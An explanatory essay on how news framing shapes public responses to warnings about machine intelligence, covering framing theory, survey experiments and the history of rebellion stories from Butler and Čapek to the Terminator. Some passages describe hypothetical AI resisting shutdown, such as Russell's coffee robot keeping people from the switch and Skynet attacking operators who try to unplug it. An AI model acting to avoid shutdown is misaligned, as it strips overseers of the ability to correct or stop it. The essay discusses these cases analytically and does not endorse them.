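# How news framing shapes the public response to warnings about machine intelligence

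## What counts as a warning, a frame and a public response

Warnings about machine intelligence are public claims that machines could gain abilities or independence that harm or displace people. Most call for action, such as a law, a pause or more research. Novelists, engineers, trade unionists and, lately, the heads of AI companies have issued them over more than 150 years. Few people read the original letter, lecture or paper. Most learn of the warning from a newspaper, television or a commentator, after someone else has chosen the headline, the picture and the person to quote in reply.

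Communication scholars call that choice framing, and have studied for decades whether it changes what audiences think. Their methods can't determine whether a warning is true. People can ridicule a sound warning or be alarmed by a groundless one, so studying how they respond to warnings requires separate terms and evidence.

A private memo about a dangerous system becomes a warning only when somebody publishes it. A forecast that machines will soon outdo people at some task is not a warning unless the forecaster adds that people will suffer as a result.

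### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

News reports often merge three fears that have little in common beyond the word "AI".

A warning about jobs concerns the harm machines can do when they work as their owners intend and nobody acts maliciously. For example, a law firm buys a system because it drafts contracts for less money, and the people who used to draft them lose their wages. People mostly propose economic remedies, such as retraining, taxes and slower adoption.

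Warnings about misuse also assume that the machine does what its user wants. The danger comes from the user, who may be a fraudster, an army or a government that watches its own citizens. People who give these warnings tend to ask for limits on who may use a system and penalties for those who abuse it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The system's behaviour departs from what its operators want, so restricting it to trustworthy operators does not help much. People who warn of this ask for shutdown tests, containment or a halt to development.

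To sort a warning, it usually helps to ask whether the machine does what its operator wants and, if so, whether the operator means harm. Some cases are mixed. For example, a criminal might release a program that nobody, including the criminal, can then stop. Ordinary faults belong to none of these groups. A program that misreads medical scans until the hospital repairs it is a bad product, but the hospital still controls it.

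An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term describes the size of a harm, not its kind. Misuse could cause harm on that scale if someone used AI to design a pandemic virus, while a loss of control can be as small as operators needing an hour to stop a program that is deleting files.

Merging fears of disruption with fears of extinction makes survey answers hard to interpret. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used a hostile AI frame with wording drawn from news stories. A single sentence in it said both that the technology "will disrupt lives" and that it "could spell the end of humanity". A respondent who reacts badly to that sentence may be worried about losing a job or about extinction, and we couldn't tell which from the answer.

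### Entman's four functions

A frame is a pattern of selection and emphasis in a text that suggests what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) proposed this definition to clarify a word that many disciplines used loosely. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as godless aggressors and presented American help for the other side as the solution.

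The same four functions appear in an invented case. An engineer at an AI company tells a conference, "Within five years we may be unable to switch off the systems we are building." Three newspapers quote the engineer word for word but frame the warning differently. A tabloid runs the headline "Our creation will turn on us" beside a still from a film about killer robots. This is the rebellion frame, which presents a machine as a creation that turns on its maker. A business daily runs the headline "AI firm talks up its product again" and mentions in the second paragraph that the company is raising money. A regional paper runs the headline "Nobody checks the off switch", and its reporter asks a retired aviation inspector for comment.

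| Function | Tabloid | Business daily | Regional paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A machine is slipping out of its makers' hands | A company is exaggerating | No outsider tests whether shutdown works |
| Cause | The makers' pride and the machine's growing will | The need to raise money | Legislators never required a test |
| Moral judgement | The makers have overreached | The engineer is insincere | Company and legislators are negligent |
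| Remedy | Stop building it | Discount the warning | Require independent tests |

The quotation is largely accurate, but readers of the three papers would blame different people and want different things. Real articles seldom include all four functions. Entman noted that one sentence may perform several of them, that many sentences perform none, and that a frame need not include all four.

What a writer leaves out matters as much. Readers of the tabloid learn nothing about inspection, so they are unlikely to ask for it. Entman's example was the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq, when news reports presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Political leaders tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy, few people took it up, and the leaders felt no pressure to discuss it. A dull remedy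 such as shutdown testing might drop out of an argument between alarm and mockery in the same way.

Entman located frames in four places: the communicator's mind, the text, the receiver's mind and a culture's stock of familiar stories. Writers and editors make a point prominent by placing it high, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol, such as the film still. But readers can notice a passing remark if it fits their ideas, and miss a point even when an editor puts it in capitals. Finding a frame in a text therefore doesn't prove that it influenced anyone. Researchers can use content analysis, which means counting features of texts by fixed coding rules, to establish how often the tabloid's version appears, but they need other methods to find out how it affects readers.

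A quotation from the other side does not necessarily balance a story. If a tabloid adds a sceptic in the last paragraph, the headline, the picture and the account of who is to blame stay the same. Entman thought journalists often mistook scattered opposing facts like this for a real challenge to the dominant frame.

### Agenda-setting, priming and new facts

Coverage can change opinion without framing. Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, define agenda-setting as the process by which more media coverage of an issue leads people to see it as more important. If AI is on the front pages for a month, people may start to see it as a major issue regardless of what journalists write about it. In priming, a related process, a prominent issue becomes a standard for judging something else. After that month, voters might judge a president on the handling of AI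 instead of on fuel prices.

Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, distinguish framing, which affects how people think about an issue, from agenda-setting and priming, which affect whether they think about it. They say agenda-setting and priming work through accessibility, the ease with which something comes to mind, while framing works through applicability, the audience's acceptance of a connection between two ideas. Their example is a news story that suggests judging tax policy by its effect on unemployment. The regional paper's story suggests judging AI systems by the standards of aircraft inspection. A reader who knows nothing about how aircraft are inspected, and doesn't learn it from the article, can't apply those standards.

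They also suspect that framing requires more attention than agenda-setting, for which mere exposure may be enough. A person who scrolls past thirty headlines about AI could come to see the issue as more important without absorbing any particular account of it.

Maxwell McCombs, a founder of agenda-setting research, does not accept the division. He treats framing as a finer version of agenda-setting, in which journalists raise the prominence of one aspect of an issue instead of the whole issue. Scheufele and Tewksbury grant that this idea has merit, but say that it blurs two different psychological processes. Entman's definition of framing relies heavily on prominence, which gives McCombs some support, and later critics have faulted the definition for that reason. Even if the psychology stays in dispute, the distinction is useful for studying AI news, because the amount of coverage and the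 mix of frames can change separately. For example, coverage of AI could triple while the share of rebellion stories stays the same.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how a matter is presented, rather than by new facts. Suppose the regional paper reports that the company's staff tried to shut down a system last week and failed. If a reader grows more worried after learning this, most people would call that persuasion by evidence. Ordinary news combines new facts with framing, because a reporter who finds a fact also decides what it means, so separating their effects takes some care.

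### Equivalence frames and emphasis frames

A frame is easiest to separate from the information it presents in the case of equivalence frames, which give the same information in logically equivalent words. In the best-known experiment, which Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as 200 people being saved, 72 percent chose it, but when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent did. A warning about AI could be framed in this way too, since "a one in ten chance of catastrophe" and "a nine in ten chance of avoiding catastrophe" are the same estimate.

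Emphasis frames draw attention to different considerations. *News Framing Effects* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2019) opens with a 1997 study in which Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people one of two news stories about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. People who read the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. Like the three reports of the engineer's remark, the two stories were not logically equivalent.

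Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, think this difference is serious enough to abandon the general term "framing". They argue that when an experimenter changes the content of a message, nobody can tell whether people reacted to the presentation or to a stronger argument. They want research to return to equivalence frames. Lecheler and de Vreese find this too narrow, because most of what journalists do goes beyond restating a number as a gain or a loss. They concede that a pair as far apart as free speech and public order may stretch the concept. Much of their interest is in recurring journalistic treatments between these extremes, such as conflict or human interest, which shift the emphasis of a story without replacing its information.

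Even equivalent wordings may convey different information. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, describes an account of this called information leakage. Sports commentators talk about a team's wins when it is doing well and its losses when it is doing badly, so listeners reasonably infer from the choice how the team is doing. In the same way, someone who hears "a one in ten chance of catastrophe" may infer that the speaker considers one in ten high.

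Sahn and her co-authors also cite a count of 372 political framing experiments, of which only 10 percent used equivalence frames. Warnings about AI reach the public almost entirely in emphasis frames, so the objection from Cacciatore and his co-authors applies to nearly all the evidence about them. That evidence still has value, but one has to compare the two texts used in each study, because the claim of a framing effect is stronger when they share more facts.

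### How a change of emphasis can change an attitude

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), use a simple model of how emphasis could work. A person holds several beliefs about a thing. Each belief has a value, which is how good or bad it makes the thing seem, and a weight, which is how much it counts at the moment of judgement. The weights add up to 1, and

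attitude = sum of (value × weight).

A hypothetical person believes that AI brings benefits (value +2), eliminates jobs (−1) and could escape human control (−4). This person usually thinks most about the benefits, but gives much more weight to the risk of losing control after reading an article about the engineer's warning.

| Belief about AI | Value | Weight before | Product | Weight after | Product |
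|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | +2 | 0.6 | +1.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Job loss | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Loss of control | −4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| **Attitude** | | | **+0.5** | | **−1.0** |

The person has gone from mildly favourable to clearly unfavourable. No belief has changed, only the weights.

In both columns benefits weigh twice as much as job loss. If that ratio holds, the attitude equals 1 − 5w, where w is the weight on loss of control. It crosses zero at w = 0.2, so a fairly small shift in attention is enough to turn this person from a supporter into an opponent. New evidence would have to change the person's beliefs much more to have a similar effect. If the article left the original weights alone but convinced the reader that a loss of control would be worse than previously thought, say −6 rather than −4, the attitude would fall only to +0.3. The value would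 have to drop to −19 for the attitude to reach −1.0.

The result depends on the person already holding the belief. For someone who thinks loss of control is nonsense and gives it a value of 0, the same change in weights lowers the attitude from +0.9 to +0.6. So the model predicts that a frame will most affect people who already hold a strong belief but rarely think about it.

This arithmetic simplifies how real readers respond. The political scientist Rune Slothuus has argued that framing works by more than shifting weights, and that a person's political awareness and values affect how framing works as well as how large its effect is. For example, a reader of the business daily's report who decides that the warning is a sales pitch may stop believing in the danger altogether, which is a change in belief rather than in weight. The arithmetic also doesn't explain where the weights come from.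 Heavy coverage could raise w as easily as a well-chosen headline could, which is partly why scholars still disagree about how to separate framing from related concepts.

### Five things a public response can mean

An attitude towards AI is itself only part of a public response, which has at least five components:

- Awareness is whether people have heard of a warning.
- Belief is whether they think it is true or likely.
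- Concern is how worried they say they are when a survey asks about a named risk.
- Priority is how high they rank the issue against others. Political scientists call this salience, a word that Entman uses for the prominence of a point in a text or in a reader's mind.
- Support for policy is whether they favour a particular measure, such as mandatory testing.

Any of these can change without the others, so they are not steps that people take in order from hearing to acting. Millions may hear of a warning and dismiss it. A person may believe that AI will escape human control in a century or so and not worry about it. Priority is a ranking, so it also depends on how much people worry about other issues. Suppose someone's worry stands at 9 out of 10 for prices, 8 for health care and 5 for AI. If worry about AI rises to 7, the order does not change. If prices and hospitals then improve, AI can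 rise to the top while worry about it stays at 7. Support for a policy such as a safety test can be high even among people who are not worried, because the test sounds sensible and seems to have no downside for them. The most worried people may not support it if they do not trust the government to run the test.

Sahn and colleagues offer some direct evidence that the components of a public response don't always change together. In January 2020 they ran an experiment with 3,510 American adults on school completion, drinking water, debris in fish and distance from hospitals. Some participants read about a problem described either by the 80 percent of people for whom things go well or by the 20 percent for whom they go badly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the negative version raised anger by 0.67 points and worry by 0.47, but raised the priority people wanted government to give the problem by only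 0.28. For drinking water, anger rose by 0.53 and priority by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Other participants in the same survey read about the problem together with a proposed remedy, both worded either positively or negatively. The wording made no detectable difference to their support for the remedy. Because these were different people, the experiment cannot show that any one person grew more worried and still declined to back a policy. But it suggests that a text can affect readers' feelings without much increasing their demand for action. The experiment used familiar issues and equivalence frames, so the exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for AI.

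The pattern agrees with a much larger body of work. Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2020) combined 138 political framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. A headline that reports "the public response" to a warning based on a single question about worry therefore covers only one of the five components, and probably one of the easier ones to change.

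### Why experiments can isolate a framing effect and polls cannot

The effect of the tabloid's report on a reader is the difference between that reader's opinion after seeing it and the opinion the same reader would have held, at the same moment, after seeing something else. Nobody can observe both opinions. A survey experiment instead compares the average answers of randomly chosen groups that see different messages before answering the same questions. If a computer randomly assigns 2,000 people to read either the tabloid's version or the regional paper's, the two groups will be alike, apart from chance differences, in age, politics, prior fear of robots and everything else, including things no researcher thought to measure. A difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the texts.

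In a framing experiment, a gap between readers' responses comes from everything that differs between the texts. If only the tabloid's version has a film still, the picture may have caused the gap. If one version contains an extra fact, the experiment has mixed framing with evidence, and random assignment cannot separate them. A careful experimenter holds the facts constant. A group that reads no frame also helps, since a gap of ten points between two frames could mean that one raised worry by ten or that each moved people by five in opposite directions.

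A poll taken after a news event lacks this protection. Suppose that 40 percent of people say in March that AI worries them, the engineer's remark leads the news in April, and the figure in May is 48 percent. Chance can account for a gap of about four points between two polls of 1,000 people each, so opinion has probably changed. The framing of the coverage could have caused the change, but so could the new information in the remark itself. Coverage of AI also grew, which could raise concern through agenda-setting, and a large employer may have announced layoffs in the same weeks. The polls can't separate these effects because they include no comparable group that lived through the same April with different headlines.

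Comparing the readers of different newspapers does not show that framing caused their different responses, because people choose what they read. The business daily's subscribers may well have been less worried than the tabloid's before the engineer gave the warning.

Experiments give clearer results by being somewhat artificial. Participants typically read one short text, see no opposing argument, and answer straight away. Outside the survey, the same person might see the tabloid's headline and then hear the business daily's version from a colleague. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing effects were small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed, so an experiment with a single unopposed text probably overstates how much that text would affect people who also see competing coverage.

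## Stories of a creation that turns on its maker

The tabloid that ran the headline "Our creation will turn on us" above the engineer's remark was using a plot much older than computers. In the best-known version, Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist brings a body to life and runs from it in disgust, and the creature kills his brother, his closest friend and his bride in revenge. Journalists have since used the plot in stories about stage robots, military software and chatbots.

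The rebellion frame has four parts: a maker, a creature with a will, a moment of revolt, and a moral about pride. The maker is usually one gifted person who ignored advice. The creature wants things for itself and can resent its treatment, but it obeys until the moment it revolts. The moral is that the revolt is the maker's punishment for taking up a power that people should leave alone. In Entman's terms, the revolt is the problem, the creature's will and the maker's pride are the causes, and the maker deserves the blame. The remedy is to stop building such creatures or to destroy the ones that exist.

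Shelley's novel doesn't fit the frame perfectly. Her creature starts out gentle and becomes violent only after its maker and nearly everyone else it meets reject it, so a reader may conclude that Frankenstein's real fault was neglect. The popular version leaves out the neglect and presents his fault as pride.

### What a claim about loss of control needs

Someone who warns of a loss of control has to defend much less than the rebellion frame contains.

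| Part | In the rebellion frame | In a loss-of-control claim |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | One overreaching inventor | Any developer or operator, including a careful one |
| Will | Resentment, hatred or a wish for freedom | Behaviour that steers towards some result, with or without feelings |
| Revolt | A single dramatic moment | Correction fails, whether in a second or over decades |
| Moral | Pride meets its punishment | None needed; the cause may be haste, competition or an honest mistake |
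| Body | Usually humanlike | None needed beyond ordinary computers |

The creature's will is the part of these stories closest to the technical claim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the connection with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if a person switches it off, so a robot that plans well enough has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike anyone. Whether real systems plan this way is a factual question that doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings.

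The two kinds of danger call for different reassurance. Someone who fears malice can be reassured that computers have no emotions, but that is irrelevant to the danger from the coffee robot. Likewise, "nobody has built a convincing android" is a fair reply to the tabloid's headline but doesn't answer the engineer it quoted.

People can lose control of a machine even if it isn't pursuing a goal. A bank, for example, may be unable to switch off a system because nobody on the staff remembers how to do the work by hand. A New Zealand newspaper printed a version of this worry in 1863, when the machines were steam engines.

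### Butler's letter of 1863

On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who had read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species* with delight. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has followed the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms.

Butler begins with how quickly machines have developed, from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the day, while animals have hardly changed. He argues that people keep the machines that are useful to them and let the others die out, much as natural selection does with animals. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He even compares the useless organs that naturalists point to in animals to the small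 knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, a remnant of a broad base that once kept the hot bowl off the table.

Butler's letter says that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and predicts that this power will do for machines what intellect has done for humans. In time, he writes, people will be to machines what horses and dogs now are to people. He expects the machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to build, feed and repair them. The machines will feel no jealousy, greed or ambition, and he thinks the people who serve them will probably live better than people do now. He sees the change coming through ordinary work, as more men each day spend their lives tending engines.

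In Butler's letter, the machines have no grievance and never revolt. The only violence is what he urges humans to commit. Near the end he declares that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and calls for every machine to be destroyed. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible proves that people are already slaves.

That last step is clever but weak. A person who won't give up the railway may be a slave to it, or may just prefer riding to walking. Butler also concedes that machines would die out without people, so their supremacy would depend on the people they ruled. But he did describe people losing control too gradually for anyone to have noticed it on any particular day, and the rebellion frame doesn't account for that.

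How seriously Butler meant this is unclear. Nine years later he put a longer version into his satirical novel *Erewhon*, and some reviewers thought he was mocking Darwin. He wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872 to apologise, calling the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd" and saying that he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His hidden target was the *Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity that Joseph Butler published in 1736. He had kept quiet about this partly because he believed a puzzle makes people think for themselves, and he compared his method to that of advertisers who post mysterious questions. In his *Preface to Second Edition* he repeated that he had never meant to laugh at Darwin and took the blame for the misunderstanding.

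These statements are good evidence that Butler admired Darwin, but weaker evidence of what he thought about machines in 1863, since he was writing much later to a man he was afraid of having offended. *Thinking Technology* quotes the historian George Dyson, who believes that the letter "did more than spoof a fashionable theory". Dyson connects Butler's pieces in The Press with New Zealand's first telegraph line, which had opened the year before between Christchurch and the port of Lyttelton. Subscribers to The Press in 1863 read the letter without the later apology or scholarship. In it, Butler argued like a naturalist, joked about flirting steam engines, and then called on people to smash every machine.

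Butler's writing on Darwin had already started a quarrel in the same newspaper. According to *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of his New Zealand writings, a dialogue he published there in December 1862 drew a hostile article and then an exchange of letters that lasted until June. In the known sequels to the machines letter, however, Butler seems to have been arguing with himself. When Primrose asked about them in *Butler and Mesopotamia* (1960), a letter to The Press, the editor pointed to a long item of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent". The scholar Joseph Jones thought Butler had very likely written it.

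Butler himself wrote the most substantial reply to his warning, about two years later. In "Lucubratio Ebria", which The Press published on 29 July 1865 and *Canterbury Pieces* reprints, he says it is a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph over mankind, as "a previous correspondent" had done. He describes tools as extra limbs. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view a machine can't revolt, because it is part of a person and not a separate creature. The essay then turns to who owns these limbs. A rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man can't, so Butler calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has seen.

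### *R.U.R.* and its critics

The revolt that Butler left out is the climax of *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes artificial workers on a remote island and sells them by the million. The title introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. The Robots are made of organic paste and look human. They feel nothing until a company scientist gives them the ability to suffer, and within ten years they have killed everyone on earth except a builder who works with his hands.

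The play has all four parts of the frame, but Čapek complicates each of them. The maker is a firm with a general manager and a cashier. The creature gains its will because people keep improving it, partly to stop it from damaging itself at work and partly because a visitor to the island pities it. Heywood Broun's *In the New York Theaters* (1922) quotes a line from the play: "It takes man to hate man." The Robots become dangerous as they become more human, which is nearly the reverse of the coffee robot, which is dangerous without being human.

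An amateur company in provincial Hradec Králové gave the play's first performance on 2 January 1921, ignoring an instruction to wait for the National Theatre in Prague. The first review therefore came from a local paper, which found both the fiction and the performance "quite impressive", according to the historian Anna Parker's essay *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* in Engelsberg Ideas. The Prague production opened on 25 January and stayed in the repertory for six years, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The long run shows that Prague audiences liked the play, but it doesn't show what they thought the play was about.

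In New York the play opened on 9 October 1922, and the critics mostly read it as social satire with thrills. The Theatre Guild's *Producer's Note* (1923) collects their praise. Alexander Woollcott called it "murderous social satire", and the critic of The Call, a socialist daily, saw an attack on industrial society. The producer chose these extracts to sell the play, so they leave out complaints. In his full review, Broun found parts of the play tiresome and the ending sentimental, although he thought the Robots' final assault was the most terrifying thing he had known in a theatre.

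Newspapers were already using a shorter description, comparing the play to *Frankenstein*. The New York Times titled its review "A Czechoslovak Frankenstein" (listed in Reilly, 2011). The Nevada State Journal, in *Russians at Large* (1922), wrote that an inventor "goes into the Frankenstein business on a wholesale scale". Few people in Nevada would have had the chance to see the play that season, and the summary mentioned an inventor, some dummies and a massacre, but not the company or its customers.

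The London critics were less enthusiastic. The Spectator's *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923) advised readers to enjoy the play as melodrama and not to mistake it for a play of ideas. In the plot, the last humans can't bargain with the Robots because someone has burned the only copy of the formula for making them. The reviewer compared this to Henry Ford losing the formula for his cars, and objected that a mass manufacturer would have at least a hundred printed copies. This is a good objection to rebellion stories generally, which tend to reduce an industry to one laboratory and one secret.

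On 21 June the theatre held a public debate about the play's meaning. The Spectator (1923) reported that the writer G. K. Chesterton took it to be about capitalism, in which the directors of an over-mechanised world might starve everybody else, while Commander Kenworthy found lessons about the madness of war. Čapek replied to the London discussion in the Saturday Review that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted in Seton Hill University's *RUR*). He also described the play as being about a product of the human brain that escapes from human hands, so the loss of control was part of his own account of it. These critics, however, argued about factories, profits and armies, and none of them treated the play as a forecast that machines would revolt.

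That argument faded, but the Robots stayed popular and came to be portrayed as metal machines. In 1922 Broun already described a Robot as "a mechanical man", although in the same paragraph he wrote of a scientist who had learned to create life. Parker notes that the Robots wore ordinary human clothes in early productions, and breastplates and riveted helmets in a New York production of 1929. In a newspaper column, Čapek (1935) complained that the world had wanted mechanical robots because it "believes in machines more than it believes in life", and declared himself defeated. Parker thinks the change turned Čapek's protest about what war and industry do to people into a fear of the robots themselves.

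### The robot that shot Harry May

A strange case of the rebellion frame in the news concerns a real machine and, probably, a real injury. In the autumn of 1932, an English inventor named Harry May showed a robot called Alpha to a crowd in Brighton. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the newspapers' version, in which Alpha sat silently in a chair while May put a pistol in its hand and crossed the room to set up a target. The two-ton machine then stood up without an order. When May told it to sit, it took a step forward. It raised the pistol while women screamed and men shouted warnings, and it shot May after he commanded it to stop.

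American newspapers eagerly repeated the story. Gizmodo's *Coming to America* calls their accounts "wildly exaggerated" and adds that some quoted May as saying he had always known that Alpha would turn on him. The Salt Lake Tribune's version, from October 1932, opens with "It was going to be a very scientific evening." io9's *The "true story" of a robot who shot his creator in 1932* calls it a mix of fact and fiction. In that telling, Alpha fires too soon and hits May, which sounds more like an accident than a deliberate attack.

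The gun seems to have misfired by accident and burned May's hand. The burn is less well documented than the legend, but for the legend to be true, Alpha would have had to get up, walk, aim and disobey, and there is little reason to think it could do any of these things by itself. *Alpha (2013)*, a page on a website about the history of robots, classes the machine as a stage act that a hidden assistant almost certainly operated. When May took it to New York in 1934, Time's *Science* pages described a chromium-plated steel figure 6 feet 4 inches tall, with a revolver in its fist and its feet bolted to the floor of Macy's department store.

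May told Time that Alpha obeyed commands through an oscillograph that traced the rise and fall of a speaker's voice. Different patterns, he said, closed different electrical circuits, which started either a motor or a recorded reply. According to the website, this explanation was showman's jargon. Even if May was telling the truth, the machine on the stage in Brighton could have misfired or responded to the wrong sound, but it could not have decided to kill him.

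By the categories used for warnings about AI, a pistol that goes off early is an ordinary fault, like a program that misreads a scan. The newspapers made the robot seem to have a will by writing that it rose without an order, and they turned the misfire into a revolt by writing that it ignored May's commands. They portrayed May as a proud man who saw his fate coming and carried on. The screaming audience made the story sound like an eyewitness account. The gun, the inventor and the injury were real, which is probably why the story was so hard to dismiss from a distance.

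Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* quotes a cautionary editorial about the shooting that the Ruston Daily Leader, in Louisiana, ran on 27 September 1932. By the end, the writer was making a broader point, that machinery had "created a revolution in our life" for wage-earners, farmers, soldiers and printers. A Louisiana editorial, very likely the same one, announced that the age of Mary Shelley's Frankenstein had arrived.

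The Depression helps to explain why such a story appealed to readers. Nearly a quarter of American workers had no job in 1932, and a robot was an easy way to picture the machine that had replaced them. By the end of the Depression, about 25 percent of jobless Americans blamed automation for their unemployment, according to a figure that Gizmodo takes from the writer Virginia Postrel. The figure fits the mood of the editorials, but it describes a minority of the unemployed several years after the shooting. It also concerns only jobs, and a reader in Ruston who feared for their wages had no special reason to fear a robot with a gun. The editorial combined the two fears in one story.

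The reports about Alpha were false, so they are a poor example of the public ignoring a sound warning about machines. They also don't show that people in 1932 were foolish to worry about machinery. The worry in the editorial was about changes in work and war that were under way, but the papers attached it to an event that hadn't happened.

### Asimov's "Frankenstein complex"

The American writer Isaac Asimov began publishing stories about robots in 1940, when he was 20. He was already tired of plots in which robots turn on their makers. He saw robots as pieces of engineering, and thought engineers would build safeguards into them, as they put handles on knives and rails on stairs. In his view, a robot that killed its designer would be a failure of design and carry no lesson about pride. In 1942 he set out his Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let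 one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

Isaac Asimov called the public's dread of a robot killing its maker the "Frankenstein complex". The phrase appears in his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), and he used the idea for decades to explain why people in his imagined future won't allow robots on Earth. It is a sharp criticism of the rebellion frame. Asimov removes the creation's resentment and the divine punishment, and his remedy is to build robots properly rather than not build them.

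But the word "complex" also frames the fear, presenting it as a symptom to treat rather than a belief that might be right. Asimov treated the fear more carefully than the label suggests. In "Little Lost Robot", a research station has weakened the first law in a few robots because ordinary ones kept interfering with dangerous work. A man loses his temper and tells one of the modified robots to get lost, so it hides among 62 robots that look exactly like it. The psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy all 63, and a colleague accuses her of a Frankenstein complex, but the robot later tries to attack her.

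Asimov rejected the story of a malicious creature, but in many of the plots he wrote for entertainment, robots follow their laws, or a modified version of them, with results that their makers didn't intend and nobody wanted. People who cite his phrase "the Frankenstein complex" to dismiss every worry about control leave out these stories.

### The Terminator as an illustration

The usual picture of a machine in revolt comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends a killer robot into the past. The robot is a metal skeleton with red eyes, covered in human skin. News editors have used the skeleton, or something like it, to illustrate articles about AI that have nothing to do with robots.

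Picture editors choose the robot skeleton partly for practical reasons. Software has no appearance, and a photograph of a data centre could belong to a story about electricity prices, but readers recognise the skeleton before they read a word. The image suggests a humanlike body and an intention to kill, though the article may mention neither, and a careful paragraph further down won't undo that impression.

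Researchers have complained for years about news stories that present AI as a creation turning on its maker. The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, wrote about headlines in which Stephen Hawking warns of the rise of the robots, next to a picture of an armed and evil-looking machine. He thought such articles summed up the scenario that AI researchers do not worry about, because they locate the danger in consciousness, evil and robots. He gave the example of a heat-seeking missile, which threatens the person it is chasing even though it has no feelings. Complaints like this show that such coverage exists, but not how common it is.

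The film is closer to the technical claim than its poster is. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. This is the same problem as the coffee robot's, except that Skynet controls nuclear weapons. An editor could illustrate that scene with a hand reaching for a plug, but the skeleton is the image people know.

### What the story adds to a warning and what it costs

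People who defend or tolerate the rebellion frame can point out that it works quickly. Scheufele and Tewksbury held that framing requires an audience able to make the connection, and almost everyone can connect a new machine with a creature that escapes control. Far fewer know how aircraft inspection works. The frame also lasts. Chesterton's reading of *R.U.R.* is now a curiosity, but the Robots' uprising is familiar even to people who have never heard of Čapek.

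Such a story can also get a warning into print. In May 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article in The Independent on the dangers of advanced AI. They used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, as the occasion. They also cautioned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, so they evidently saw that the film could make their warning harder to take seriously.

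The caution was reasonable, because readers who know an idea mainly from films may treat every later mention of it as fiction. This is poor logic, but it can still affect how they respond to a headline. Butler dealt with a similar mistake in 1863, before he wrote about machines. An opponent of Darwin had argued in The Press that the theory was an old tune, like one on a barrel organ. Butler, writing as "A. M.", reduced the argument to "Old fallacies are constantly recurring. Therefore Darwin's theory is a fallacy." He added that a careless observer may find it hard to tell a real discovery from a discredited one. In the same way, a danger can resemble a film plot and still be real.

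Associating machine intelligence with malice may do more harm than associating it with fiction, because even readers who take the warning seriously still expect malice. They will look for the wrong evidence, so they will be frightened by a chatbot that writes something hostile, although it may be harmless, but not by a polite system that nobody can switch off. They may also favour the wrong remedy, since these stories make people think of refusing to build the machine or smashing it, but not of testing whether it can be shut down.

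Chong and Druckman's arithmetic helps to clarify the dispute. In the earlier example, an article about the engineer's warning moved a hypothetical person from +0.5 to −1.0 by making loss of control weigh more. Suppose the article carries a picture of the Terminator, which persuades this person that loss of control is only a film plot. The value of that belief then goes from −4 to 0, and the attitude ends at +0.6, slightly more favourable to AI than the +0.5 the person started with.

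That happens, though, only if the picture destroys the belief almost completely. With the new weights, the attitude stays below its starting point of +0.5 as long as the belief's value is below −0.25. If the picture halves the belief, from −4 to −2, the attitude is −0.2, so the warning still works, but less well. The numbers are invented, but they show that both sides could be right about different readers. Even a crude reminder may be enough for someone who already half-believes in the danger, while someone who finds it silly gets another reason to laugh. Only experiments can measure which group is larger and how much a menacing picture moves either of them.

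## Computers described as brains

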